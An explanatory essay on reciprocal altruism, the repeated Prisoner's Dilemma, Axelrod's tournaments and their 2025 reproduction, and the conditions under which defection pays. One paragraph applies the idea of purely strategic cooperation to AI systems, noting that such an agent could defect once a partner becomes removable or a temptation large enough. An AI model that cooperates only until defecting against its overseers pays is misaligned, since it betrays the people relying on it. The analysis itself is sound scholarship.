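# Reciprocal altruism between non-kin, and whether cooperative agents keep cooperating when defection pays

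## What is reciprocal altruism, and why does helping non-relatives need explaining?

Reciprocal altruism is help given to a non-relative at an immediate loss to the helper, who benefits in the long run because the recipient later returns the help. The American evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers (1943–2026) proposed the theory in 1971 to explain why animals, including humans, sometimes make sacrifices to help individuals outside their family. Game theorists had been working since about 1950 on a more abstract version of the same problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and biologists later borrowed their tools. The combined theory describes fairly exactly when cooperation benefits a self-interested agent and when it stops doing so.

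In biology, an act is altruistic if it lowers the actor's own reproductive fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring, and raises another organism's. Motives do not matter, so the term applies even to insects, which presumably do not intend to be kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives sterile worker ants and bees as the extreme case, since they leave no offspring and spend their lives helping the queen reproduce.

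### The puzzle of costly help

Natural selection favours traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce, so a trait that helps others but makes its bearer less likely to do so ought to die out. Vervet monkeys, for example, give alarm calls when they see a predator. A caller draws attention to itself, while a monkey that keeps quiet avoids that risk and still hears the others' warnings. Quiet monkeys should therefore leave more offspring than callers, and after enough generations there should be no callers left.

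Many mid-twentieth-century biologists assumed that such behaviour evolved for the good of the group or the species. Groups full of callers might well outlast groups of silent monkeys, but callers still become rarer within each group, and individuals reproduce much faster than whole groups die out and replace one another. A single selfish mutant among altruists benefits from their help without giving any, so it leaves more descendants than its neighbours, probably long before the group suffers for it. Richard Dawkins later called this "subversion from within". George Williams and John Maynard Smith pressed the objection in the 1960s, and most evolutionary biologists dropped the old group-level explanation, though refined versions have since come back.

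In 1964, William Hamilton gave a better explanation for help between relatives by showing that a gene for helping can spread if the help goes to kin, who are likely to carry copies of it. Biologists call this kin selection. Under Hamilton's rule, the gene can spread when rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, the probability that the two share a given gene through common descent. Relatedness is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for full cousins, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost when helping a full sibling and more than eight times the cost when helping a full cousin. Field studies of several bird species support this, finding that the "helpers" that assist a breeding pair are much more likely to assist relatives.

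For unrelated individuals r is roughly zero, so no benefit, however large, satisfies the rule. Yet animals do help non-relatives and even members of other species, as an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* points out. Kin selection cannot explain these cases.

### Trivers's model

Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, worked through the case of a drowning man. Suppose he has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody jumps in. A bystander who jumps in has a one-in-twenty chance of drowning, in which case both die; otherwise both live. If the two never meet again, the bystander has risked death for no benefit, and selection should favour staying on the bank. But if the roles later reverse and the man repays the favour, each has replaced a one-in-two chance of dying with about a one-in-ten chance, from one in twenty as the rescuer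 and one in twenty as the rescued. Both are then much more likely to survive than if neither had helped, even if they are unrelated.

The delay between receiving help and returning it makes cheating possible. Someone who accepts a rescue but later refuses to return it does even better than someone who reciprocates, with a total risk of only one in twenty. For the exchange to survive, cheats have to lose something, which in Trivers's model is future help. If the partner notices and refuses every later rescue, the cheat has avoided one small risk but then faces many large ones alone.

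Trivers argued that reciprocal altruism works only under certain conditions. Chances to help must come up many times in a lifetime. The same individuals must keep meeting, which favours long-lived species whose members stay together in stable groups. Partners must also be similarly exposed to trouble, so that over the years each can help the other about as much, with about the same sacrifice. Trivers thought a strict dominance hierarchy made reciprocal altruism less likely, because a dominant animal has little reason to trade for food it can simply take.

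Helpers must also be able to spot cheats, which usually requires recognizing partners and remembering what they did. People are worse at this than one might expect. *The psychology of reciprocal altruism* (Stevens and Duque, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants remembered a partner's previous action less accurately as they dealt with more partners and as more encounters with others came in between. Delay is also a problem, because the longer the gap before repayment, the more likely the partner is to die or forget.

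Reciprocal altruism is also hard to get started. The first reciprocal altruist in a population has nobody to trade with, so it loses by helping and gets nothing back. Moore (1984), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Sharing*, noted that the biologists who had tackled this problem all relied on chance, kin selection or group selection to explain how the trait became established. One suggestion was that animals first evolved to help kin, then lost the ability to tell kin from others, and later evolved to withhold help from non-relatives who gave nothing back. If that is right, reciprocity better explains why help between non-relatives persists than how it began.

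### Cheating, gratitude and guilt

Trivers divided cheating into two kinds. A gross cheater takes help and returns nothing. A subtle cheater reciprocates, but always gives a little less than the partner would have given if their positions were reversed. Gross cheating is easy to recognise, and the remedy is to stop helping. Subtle cheating is harder to deal with, because the victim may still be better off staying in the relationship than leaving it. Suppose one partner gives up 1 unit of benefit with each favour and gets back 2 when a fair return would be 5. That partner still gains 1 unit per exchange, and would gain nothing by leaving.

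Trivers argued that human emotions evolved largely to manage this problem. Gratitude prompts people to return help, and to return more when the help was hard to give or did a lot of good. Moral anger, which Trivers called moralistic aggression, stops a victim from continuing to help a cheat and frightens the cheat into behaving better. Guilt leads a cheat to make amends before the partnership breaks up. By the same logic, some cheats should fake such emotions, for example by pretending to feel remorse, and the people they might fool should become suspicious. The abstract of *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* also lists friendship, sympathy, trust and some forms of hypocrisy. It describes every human being as having both altruistic and cheating tendencies, whose balance depends on development and surroundings.

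This account of what the emotions are for is a hypothesis, and plausible stories about function are easy to invent. If this one is even roughly right, guilt may have evolved because honest dealing usually benefited the person who practiced it. But someone who feels guilt doesn't weigh the benefits afresh each time, and may pass up a betrayal that would benefit them now.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

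Trivers observed that two individuals who repeatedly get the chance to help each other are in the same position as players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This is a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which two prisoners must each decide whether to confess and betray the other. The usual payoffs to the player choosing a row are these:

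| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma.

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting earns more in both cases, so in game theory terms it strictly dominates cooperating. A player can work this out without guessing what the other will do or even knowing the other's payoffs. But if both players reason this way, they earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

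Helping has the same structure. If help costs the giver c and brings the receiver b, with b larger than c, then T is b, R is b − c, P is 0 and S is −c, which puts the four payoffs in the required order, according to EvoLudo's online tutorial *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Ordinary trade also has this structure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, but if both keep theirs, neither gets the cap they prefer.

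The reward of 3 is also higher than 2.5, the average of T and S. If the reward were below that average, two players in a repeated game could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round.

In evolution the payoffs stand for offspring, and whether altruism spreads depends on who meets whom. If a population is half altruists and half selfish types, and they pair at random for a single round, altruists average 1.5 and selfish types average 3, so the altruists dwindle. If altruists meet only altruists, they get 3 each, the selfish types get 1 each, and altruism spreads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism concludes from a similar game that altruism can evolve only if its benefits fall on other altruists more often than chance would allow. Kin selection achieves this through shared ancestry. Reciprocity can achieve it even in pairs that form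 at random, because reciprocators soon stop helping partners who do not help back.

Players can reciprocate only if they meet more than once. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players meet over multiple rounds, and each can respond to the other's past moves. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance after each round that they will meet again. A player using Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. This strategy won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's well-known computer tournaments. A player using grim trigger, a harsher strategy, cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever.

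A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. A strategy resists invasion if, once a whole population plays it, a rare newcomer playing something else does no better. In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but repetition adds others. In comments on a draft of Flood's report, John Nash described the strategy now called grim trigger and observed that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

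A defector who enters a population of Tit for Tat players earns 5 in the first round with each partner and 1 in every round after that, while the residents keep earning 3 per round from one another. If the relationship is likely to last, the defector earns less overall. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't guarantee it, because a population of defectors can resist a lone cooperator in the same way. A single Tit for Tat player among defectors earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, slightly less than the defectors earn from one another. This is Moore's problem of the first altruist.

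Tit for Tat and grim trigger are forms of direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you. Indirect reciprocity means treating a partner according to their reputation for how they have treated others. People who have never met can then cooperate, as long as they can learn each other's reputations.

### What resembles reciprocity

Much cooperation involves no temptation to cheat. An insect pollinates a flower and feeds on the same visit, so both gain at nearly the same moment, and either can stop if the other cheats. Moore distinguishes cases by the time lag between giving help and receiving it. Ordinary self-interest explains the behaviour when the return is immediate, so a theory of reciprocity is needed only when the return is delayed. If a friend saves somebody from drowning and the chance to return the favour comes ten years later, little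 stops the beneficiary from refusing.

Other help is a by-product of something the helper does for its own sake. Trivers's own example of warning calls in birds arguably belongs here. He suggested that a bird gains by warning its neighbours because a predator that catches none of them is less likely to keep hunting in the area. The caller would benefit whether or not any neighbour ever called in return. Even a balanced exchange of favours may not be reciprocity. Stevens and Duque describe cases in which two animals help each other often simply because they spend a lot of time close together, without either adjusting its help to what the other has done.

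Coercion is a third possible explanation, and Moore thought biologists had underrated it. A chimpanzee with meat often gives some to others that beg. This could be an investment in future favours, or a way to eat the rest in peace, since the beggars might otherwise attack. Moore preferred the second explanation and found a human parallel among the Hadza of East Africa, where a hunter who failed to share a large animal risked violent retaliation. Coercion explains food sharing better than rescue, because a hungry rival can threaten the owner of a carcass, while a drowning person can do little to threaten a potential rescuer.

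The term "reciprocal altruism" is confusing. Trivers first called the paper "The Evolution of Delayed Return Altruism", which was arguably clearer, but Hamilton, as a reviewer, suggested the title that stuck. Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, classifies social behaviour by its effect on lifetime reproduction, so help that eventually repays the helper counts as mutualism rather than altruism. Many biologists now just say "reciprocity".

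The differences matter most when circumstances change. A bee has no reason to abandon a flower just because it won't return, and a chimpanzee that shares under threat will presumably stop once the threat is gone. Reciprocity is more fragile, because a reciprocator could gain by defecting on almost any day and holds back only to preserve future cooperation. That reason may eventually fail because the partner is about to leave for good, nobody will find out, or one side has grown so strong that it no longer needs the other.

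In strategic cooperation, an agent cooperates only because it expects to benefit over time, so it should defect once defection would benefit it more. In valued cooperation, an agent values cooperation at least partly for its own sake and may keep cooperating even then. Until defection becomes the better option, the two kinds of agent can behave identically, so a long record of fair dealing does not by itself reveal which kind an animal, a business partner or an AI system is.

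## What did Axelrod's tournaments show, and do the results hold up?

No strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is best against every partner. The best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect from the start. But a partner playing grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever, so in a long game the best reply is to cooperate from the start. A player has to make the first move before learning anything about the partner, so that move can't be right for both. How well a strategy does therefore depends on which strategies it plays against. Robert Axelrod studied this around 1980 by collecting computer programs from other people and making them play one another.

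### The two tournaments

The first tournament had fourteen entries, from game theorists in psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology. Axelrod (1984) explains in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that it was a round robin, in which each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program called Random that cooperated half the time. Every match lasted 200 rounds, which the entrants knew in advance, and used the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two programs would score 600 points each if they always cooperated and 200 each if they always defected. Axelrod ranked the programs by their average score over all matches. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest program in the tournament and won with 504.

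Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, except possibly in the last couple of rounds. The eight nice programs took the top eight places, with average scores between 472 and 504. The highest-scoring of the other programs averaged 401.

Axelrod then circulated a detailed analysis of these results and invited entries for a second tournament. He received 62 from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and added Random to make 63 strategies. Anyone could submit Tit for Tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen.

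The main rule change was that entrants did not know how long a match would last, so they could not plan a defection for the final round. Axelrod announced a 0.346% chance of the match ending after each round, a continuation probability (δ) of 0.99654, which gives a median length of 200 rounds. In practice, he drew five match lengths in advance and used the same five for every pair.

### Winning without beating anyone

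Tit for Tat cannot outscore its partner in a match. It defects only in the round after the partner defects, so it never defects more often than the partner. When only one player defects in a round, that player gains five points on the other. Tit for Tat therefore ties if the partner cooperated in the final round, and finishes five points behind if the partner defected.

A match from the first tournament shows why this did not matter. One program, Joss, played like Tit for Tat except that 10% of the time it defected after the other player had cooperated. They cooperated for five rounds, and then Joss defected. Tit for Tat retaliated in the next round, Joss retaliated in the round after, and they kept taking turns defecting. In round 25 Joss defected unprovoked again, and from then on both defected in every round. Joss won the match by 241 to 236, but both scores were about 40% of what steady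 cooperation would have earned, and Joss finished the tournament twelfth out of fifteen.

Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to five properties. It was nice, which kept it out of needless conflict. It was provocable, answering a defection at once, and forgiving, returning to cooperation as soon as the partner did. It was not envious, in that it did not try to outscore the partner. It was also simple enough for a partner to see that cooperating was the best way to deal with it. In a short summary of *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod wrote that such reciprocity "succeeds by eliciting cooperation from others, not by defeating them".

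The evidence for these properties is uneven. Niceness has the strongest support, with a correlation of 0.58 between being nice and scoring well in the second tournament. Support for forgiveness comes from the first tournament, where an entry that played grim trigger finished near the bottom of the eight nice programs because it never cooperated again after a defection, even with programs that would have gone back to cooperating. The evidence for simplicity is weak. Tit for Tat was the simplest program in both tournaments, but short programs did no better on average than long ones in the second.

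### The 2025 reproduction

For decades nobody could check these results properly. The code from the first tournament is lost. For the second, the University of Michigan still hosts the Fortran code for the entries, but not the final version of the program that ran the tournament. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the entries working again by changing the Fortran just enough for modern computers to compile it. They then wrote a Python program that calls each original function for its move, round by round. This avoided the errors that could have come from rewriting the strategies from published descriptions.

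They also had to work out one of the match lengths. Axelrod's original paper mentioned five games per pair but listed only four lengths: 63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds. It gave the average as 151, so the missing length should be 156.

The team could not repeat the tournament exactly, because some entries make random choices and nobody has Axelrod's random seed, so they ran it 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in 1980, won about 31%. Their average scores were close, at 2.878 and 2.861 points per round. Tit for Tat was the most likely winner, but Axelrod ran the tournament only once, and there was roughly a one-in-three chance that another program would have won.

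Borufsen's program is a more elaborate Tit for Tat. It normally copies the partner's last move, but it can break out of mutual defection and of the alternating retaliation that ruined the match with Joss. Every 25 rounds it checks how often the partner has cooperated and starts defecting if the partner looks random or very uncooperative.

In the reproduction, 40 of the 63 strategies changed rank, mostly by one to three places. Most surprisingly, the original runner-up, by Danny Champion, fell to twelfth. This program cooperates for ten rounds, plays Tit for Tat for fifteen, and then defects only if the partner has just defected, the partner has cooperated less than 60% of the time overall, and a random draw also calls for defection. The Fortran code counts the partner's cooperative moves but never reset that count at the start of a match, so a leftover count could distort the next match.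 Knight and colleagues fixed the bug before running the program. They could not tell whether it had affected the 1980 result, because Axelrod may have run each match separately, which would have started the count at zero anyway.

The general pattern held up. The top programs still cooperated almost perfectly with one another, and programs that defected more than half the time finished at the bottom. Across the tournament, players cooperated in 75% of moves.

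### A wider field and a little noise

The same team then asked what would have happened if other people had entered. They took 209 more strategies from Axelrod-Python, an open-source software library, and worked out the result of adding every possible set of one to four of them to the original 63, which makes almost 79 million tournaments. The table gives the share that each of the two leading programs won.

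| Strategies added | Tit for Tat | Borufsen's program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% |

Even with four newcomers, the original entries won about 98% of the time. But the newcomers did better when all 272 strategies played together. The best of Axelrod's entries, Borufsen's, came 16th, and Tit for Tat finished lower still. Eleven of the fifteen strategies above Borufsen's were trained by machine rather than designed by people. The leading strategies cooperated strongly with one another but took advantage of weaker ones, whereas Tit for Tat never defects first. Knight and colleagues found that the leading strategies fitted a revised set of rules better than Axelrod's. Under the revised rules, a strategy should be "a little envious" and may be clever.

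Tit for Tat is hard to beat among the strategies Axelrod happened to collect, but only moderately good among a much more varied set. I would not call that a failed replication, because the original result is real, but it applies more narrowly than its reputation suggests.

Mistakes also hurt Tit for Tat. The team reran the original field with noise, giving each move a 1% chance of being reversed. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, less than the average player, while Tit for Tat cooperated 70% of the time and dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program came tenth. An accidental defection can set off the same chain of retaliation between two otherwise cooperative players that Joss's programmed defections did, which is why later theorists proposed more forgiving variants. The comparison is a bit unfair to the 1980 entrants, who were writing for a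 game without errors. Many would presumably have planned for mistakes if the rules had included them.

### How much depends on the design of the tournament?

Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) argued in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that Tit for Tat won because of Axelrod's choices of format, scoring and payoffs. They started from the published scores of the first tournament and changed one choice at a time. (Anatol Rapoport, who submitted Tit for Tat, is a different person.)

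Their scoring objection is the least convincing. They pointed out that most sports rank competitors by matches won, not points scored. Ranked by wins, Tit for Tat comes last with none, while the program with the most wins was among the bottom five on points. But counting wins changes the game, because cooperation helps both players equally and so gives nothing to a player who cares only about finishing ahead. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a dilemma because each player cares about its own payoff, and Axelrod's scoring kept that feature.

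To test the effect of format, Rapoport and colleagues divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five and had the group winners play a final. They did this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit for Tat won only 11% of these tournaments. The program ranked second in Axelrod's tournament won 30%, and the one ranked sixth won about 25%.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because the finals were extremely close. In one, the sixth-placed program beat Tit for Tat by 1,796 points to 1,795. The scores suggest that the two programs that did best in this format defected in the last two rounds of each match. Against Tit for Tat, a program gains nothing by doing this, because it scores 5 + 1 instead of 3 + 3, but Tit for Tat loses five points. The programs could do this only because they knew that every match would end after round 200, which programs in Axelrod's second tournament did not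 know. The same kind of program also won in this format, with the eight nice programs taking 99.7% of the victories.

The objection about the field of entrants is much stronger. Axelrod had already noticed that a couple of unsuccessful programs acted as "kingmakers", because the scores against them were the main difference between the good programs. The most important was a program called Downing, against which Tit for Tat averaged 597 points and the third-placed program only 158. Leaving those matches out of the published scores puts the third-placed program ahead of Tit for Tat, with an average of about 509 to 498, so a single odd entry decided the first tournament. Someone dealing with one particular partner has little reason to care how a strategy would have done against Downing.

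Axelrod's own book lists three programs that would have beaten Tit for Tat in the first tournament if anyone had entered them. One was the sample program he had sent to prospective entrants to show them the format. He also tested the second tournament's result by constructing six hypothetical tournaments, each with a very different mix of strategies. Tit for Tat won five and came second in the other. That test is useful, but all six tournaments drew on strategies that people had submitted to the same contest.

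The effect of the payoffs is harder to judge, because Axelrod used only one of the infinitely many sets that satisfy the definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In experiments that Rapoport and colleagues cite, people played seven versions of the game and cooperated between about 27% and 77% of the time, depending on the payoffs. The least cooperative version had T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −50, so one successful betrayal was worth as much as fifty rounds of mutual cooperation. Rapoport and colleagues suspected that Tit for Tat would lose a tournament with even more extreme payoffs, but they did not run one. The 2025 reproduction used Axelrod's original payoffs, so it didn't test this either.

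### Players who adapt to each other

Both tournaments were contests between fixed programs. Some adjusted their play within a match, but nobody could rewrite a program during a tournament after seeing how the others behaved. The closest thing to real adaptation came between the two tournaments, when people read the first results and designed new entries.

Tit for Two Tats, the sample program that would have won the first tournament, defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th. Other entrants had read the same report, which praised forgiveness, and had written programs to exploit forgiving players. One of these, Tester, defected in the first round. If its partner retaliated, Tester cooperated once and then played Tit for Tat. Otherwise, it soon began defecting every other round.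 Tit for Two Tats never retaliated, because Tester never defected against it twice in a row. Tester finished only 46th because its early defections lost it too many points against other programs, but it substantially lowered the scores of the forgiving programs it exploited.

The published results of the first tournament also helped Tit for Tat in the second. Knight and colleagues point out that many people designed their second-round programs to resemble it or cooperate with it because they knew it had won. Its second win was therefore not independent confirmation of the first.

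Programs that tried to learn about their partners mostly did badly. Downing estimated how often its partner cooperated after Downing cooperated and after it defected, then chose the moves it expected to score best in the long run. It began by assuming that the partner would not respond to its behaviour, so it defected in the first two rounds and provoked retaliation from programs that would otherwise have cooperated. Axelrod thought that such programs also made a deeper mistake by treating the partner as a fixed part of the environment. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player reacts to the other, and none of the entries handled this well. But those programs date from around 1980. The machine-trained strategies in the 272-strategy field are fairly complicated, and they beat nearly everything that people had designed by hand.

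Axelrod also used the second tournament to simulate many rounds of selection, in which each strategy's share of the population grew or shrank according to its score. Tit for Tat led throughout and was still growing after a thousand generations. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that wasn't nice, did well for about two hundred generations by exploiting weak players, but it died out after those players began to disappear.

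But this simulation only changed the proportions of existing strategies, and no new ones could appear. The Runestone Academy textbook chapter *Conclusions* discusses whether a strategy like Tit for Tat could arise by mutation and then withstand competition from its own descendants. Its simulations suggest that nicer strategies can invade populations of defectors, but that defectors can also invade populations that have become too nice. A tournament shows how a given set of strategies perform against one another, but it gives much less guidance about which strategies players will end up using if they can keep redesigning them in response to each other.

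### From tournaments to biology

Evolution is open-ended in this way, and Axelrod applied the results to it with William Hamilton, the biologist who had explained help between relatives. *The Evolution of Cooperation*, their 1981 paper in *Science*, has the same title as Axelrod's later book. It tre
ats points as offspring and strategies as inherited behaviour, so reciprocity can spread among animals that do not understand the game.

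The approach also suggested how reciprocity could start when the first altruist has nobody to trade with. Suppose that δ is 0.9, so that a relationship lasts ten rounds on average. Two defectors earn 10 points each over the relationship. A Tit for Tat player earns 9 points with a defector, because it loses the first round, but 30 points with another Tit for Tat player. If a share p of its relationships are with its own kind, it earns 30p + 9(1 − p) on average, which is more than 10 once p is above about 5%. A small cluster of reciprocators can therefore succeed even when nearly everyone else defects, although a lone reciprocator still fails. A family living close together would be one such cluster.

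Defectors cannot return in the same way. Axelrod showed that if a population of nice strategies can resist a single intruder, it can also resist a cluster of them. He concluded that cooperation tends to ratchet upwards once it has started. The proof assumes that players make no mistakes and that relationships last long enough to be worth protecting.

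## When does defection pay in a repeated relationship?

Axelrod proved that a cooperative population can keep defectors out if relationships last long enough to be worth protecting. How long they must last depends on the payoffs and on how the partner responds to a defection.

We compare strategies by expected total payoff, multiplying each future payoff by the chance of reaching it. The next round happens with probability δ, the one after with probability δ², and so on. Earning 3 points in every round is therefore worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), or 30 points at δ = 0.9. The calculations below assume strategic cooperation, meaning that each player cares only about its own expected total.

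### Grim trigger and Tit for Tat

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates expects R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and then P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Waiting before defecting doesn't help, because every round of cooperation looks the same as the one before. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

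Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for δ is 2/4, or 1/2. At that point the relationship lasts two rounds on average, and the 2 points gained by defecting equal the expected loss afterwards. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) points out that grim trigger is the strongest punishment available in this game. If δ is too low for grim trigger to deter defection, no gentler strategy can deter it either.

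Tit for Tat allows a second kind of cheating, because it goes back to cooperating as soon as the partner does. A player can defect, accept one round of retaliation while cooperating, and then defect again. This earns T, S, T, S and so on. Over each pair of rounds, steady cooperation earns R + δR and alternating earns T + δS, so cooperation holds only if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With the usual payoffs, δ must be at least 2/3 for steady cooperation to do as well against Tit for Tat as alternating between defection and cooperation. For example, at δ = 0.6 a player expects 7.5 points from steady cooperation, 6.5 from permanent defection and 7.8 from alternating. No other plans need checking, because Tit for Tat responds only to the other player's last move, so the player's best plan depends only on whether Tit for Tat is about to cooperate or defect. δ must therefore meet two thresholds, one for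 permanent defection and one for alternating, and the payoffs determine which is higher.

A threat also works better if carrying it out is in the punisher's interest. Grim trigger meets this condition because the best reply to a partner who will always defect is to defect. Tit for Tat often does not. If two Tit for Tat players have been cooperating and one defects once, retaliating starts an endless alternation of defections that is worth about 26 points to the retaliator at δ = 0.9, while letting the defection pass would be worth 30.

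### One large temptation

These thresholds assume that every round offers the same temptation, but real relationships have quiet years and then an unusual opportunity. Let G be the extra gain from defecting now instead of cooperating, and suppose the defection ends cooperation for good. The defector then loses R − P in each later round, so defection pays when

G > δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

With R − P = 2, the right-hand side is 18 at δ = 0.9 and 198 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 1/2 it is 2, which equals the ordinary gain from defecting, T − R, so this is the grim trigger threshold again. In Axelrod's second tournament, where δ was 0.99654, a single defection would have had to gain about 576 extra points to make up for a permanent breakdown, but no round offered more than 2. The tournament therefore provides a lot of evidence about small, frequent temptations but none about rare, enormous ones.

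For any δ below 1, there is some G large enough to make defection pay. A long record of cooperation doesn't rule out defection, because the temptation may never have been that large. The loss from defecting is also smaller than the formula implies if the defector can easily find another partner who hasn't heard about the defection.

### A partner who can be removed

So far the victim has stayed around to retaliate. Suppose instead that the defection removes the partner for good, and the defector earns W in each later round alone. Here δ is the chance that there is another round at all, with or without the partner. Defection now pays when

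G + δ(W − R)/(1 − δ) > 0.

If W is at least as large as R, defection pays for any positive G, however high δ is, because nobody is left to punish the defector. If W is less than R, the partner has some protection, but only because its cooperation is worth more to the defector than its absence, and a threat to retaliate afterwards doesn't add to that protection.

When W is larger than R, a longer future makes attacking more attractive, because the attacker has more time to enjoy the proceeds. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) found this kind of effect in a model of conflict. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested a related model on 72 students in Los Angeles.

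In the experiment, two players competed for 100 points per round, and each had to spend 30 on something like arms. If both chose to settle, they split the prize and earned 20 each. If either chose conflict, 30 points of the prize were lost and a random draw decided who got the rest, so each player earned 5 on average. The winner then collected all 100 points in every later round without buying arms, while the loser got nothing. Compared with settling, conflict lowered a player's average earnings by 15 points in the first round and raised them by 30 in each later round, so it was more profitable whenever δ was above 1/3.

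Participants chose conflict 27% of the time at δ = 0, 63% at δ = 0.5 and 66% at δ = 0.75. Peace required both players to settle, which happened in 51%, 13% and 8% of pairs respectively. McBride and Skaperdas took these values of δ from Pedro Dal Bó's earlier experiment on the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where raising δ from 0 to 0.75 made people cooperate about four times as often. The same change had opposite effects because victims could retaliate in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in McBride and Skaperdas's game.

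The experimenters designed the game so that conflict would be profitable at the higher values of δ. Arms used up 60 of every 100 points, and the players had no way to agree to disarm. The critical δ would be higher if arms used up fewer points or a fight destroyed more. It would be 0.9 if arms used up 10 points in total and a fight destroyed 90.

### The folk theorem and its neglected half

When removal is impossible and δ is high enough, mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, but it is one of very many. The general result is called the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a version of it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showing that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs, as long as each gets more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile partner. The strategies in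 their proof also punish anyone who fails to punish, which makes the punishments credible.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always guarantee itself P by defecting. P is 1 point with the usual payoffs, so players can sustain any feasible average above 1 point each. The proof is easy because players can punish any departure from the agreed pattern by returning to permanent defection. James Friedman had already shown in 1971 that this kind of punishment works for any outcome that every player prefers to a one-shot equilibrium.

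Many of these equilibria are unattractive, because a long future can sustain exploitation as well as fair dealing. Suppose one player defects every other round while the other always cooperates. The first averages about 4 points per round and the second about 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, the exploited player does better by continuing to cooperate once δ reaches about 0.85, because permanent defection would yield only 1 point per round.

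Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every δ, which people often leave out when they cite the folk theorem as a reason for optimism. So even a long future does not ensure cooperation, and the theorem gives no way to predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

Laboratory evidence supports this. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people who played the repeated game several times with different partners. By the seventh game, 14% cooperated in the first round when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, compared with 49% when it could. Even when cooperation could be an equilibrium, then, about half of the participants defected in the first round.

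One reason is that the grim trigger threshold assumes the partner will cooperate. A player who isn't sure of this also has to consider S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, which does not appear in the formula. Suppose the partner plays either grim trigger or permanent defection. The table shows, for the usual payoffs, how likely the partner must be to play grim trigger for the player to do better by playing it too.

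| δ | Chance needed that the partner plays grim trigger |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

Economists call cooperation "risk dominant" when a 50% chance that the other player will cooperate is enough to make it worthwhile, which here requires a δ of at least 0.6. This stricter test predicts behaviour somewhat better. In the pooled data, 56% cooperated in the first round of the seventh game when cooperation was risk dominant and 16% when it was not. But cooperation rates differed widely between two experiments that passed the test with a δ of 0.875. In one, 86% cooperated, and in the other, where a betrayed player lost far more, only about a third did.

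Talking can help players reach the better equilibrium. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play against a chatbot running on GPT-5.2, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and a δ of 0.8. That δ is well above the grim trigger threshold of 0.35 for those payoffs, yet participants who could not communicate with the chatbot cooperated in only 49% of rounds. When participants could chat with it once before each game, they cooperated in 84% of rounds. The chat did not change the payoffs or δ, so it presumably worked by changing what people expected or felt committed to.

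### A known last round

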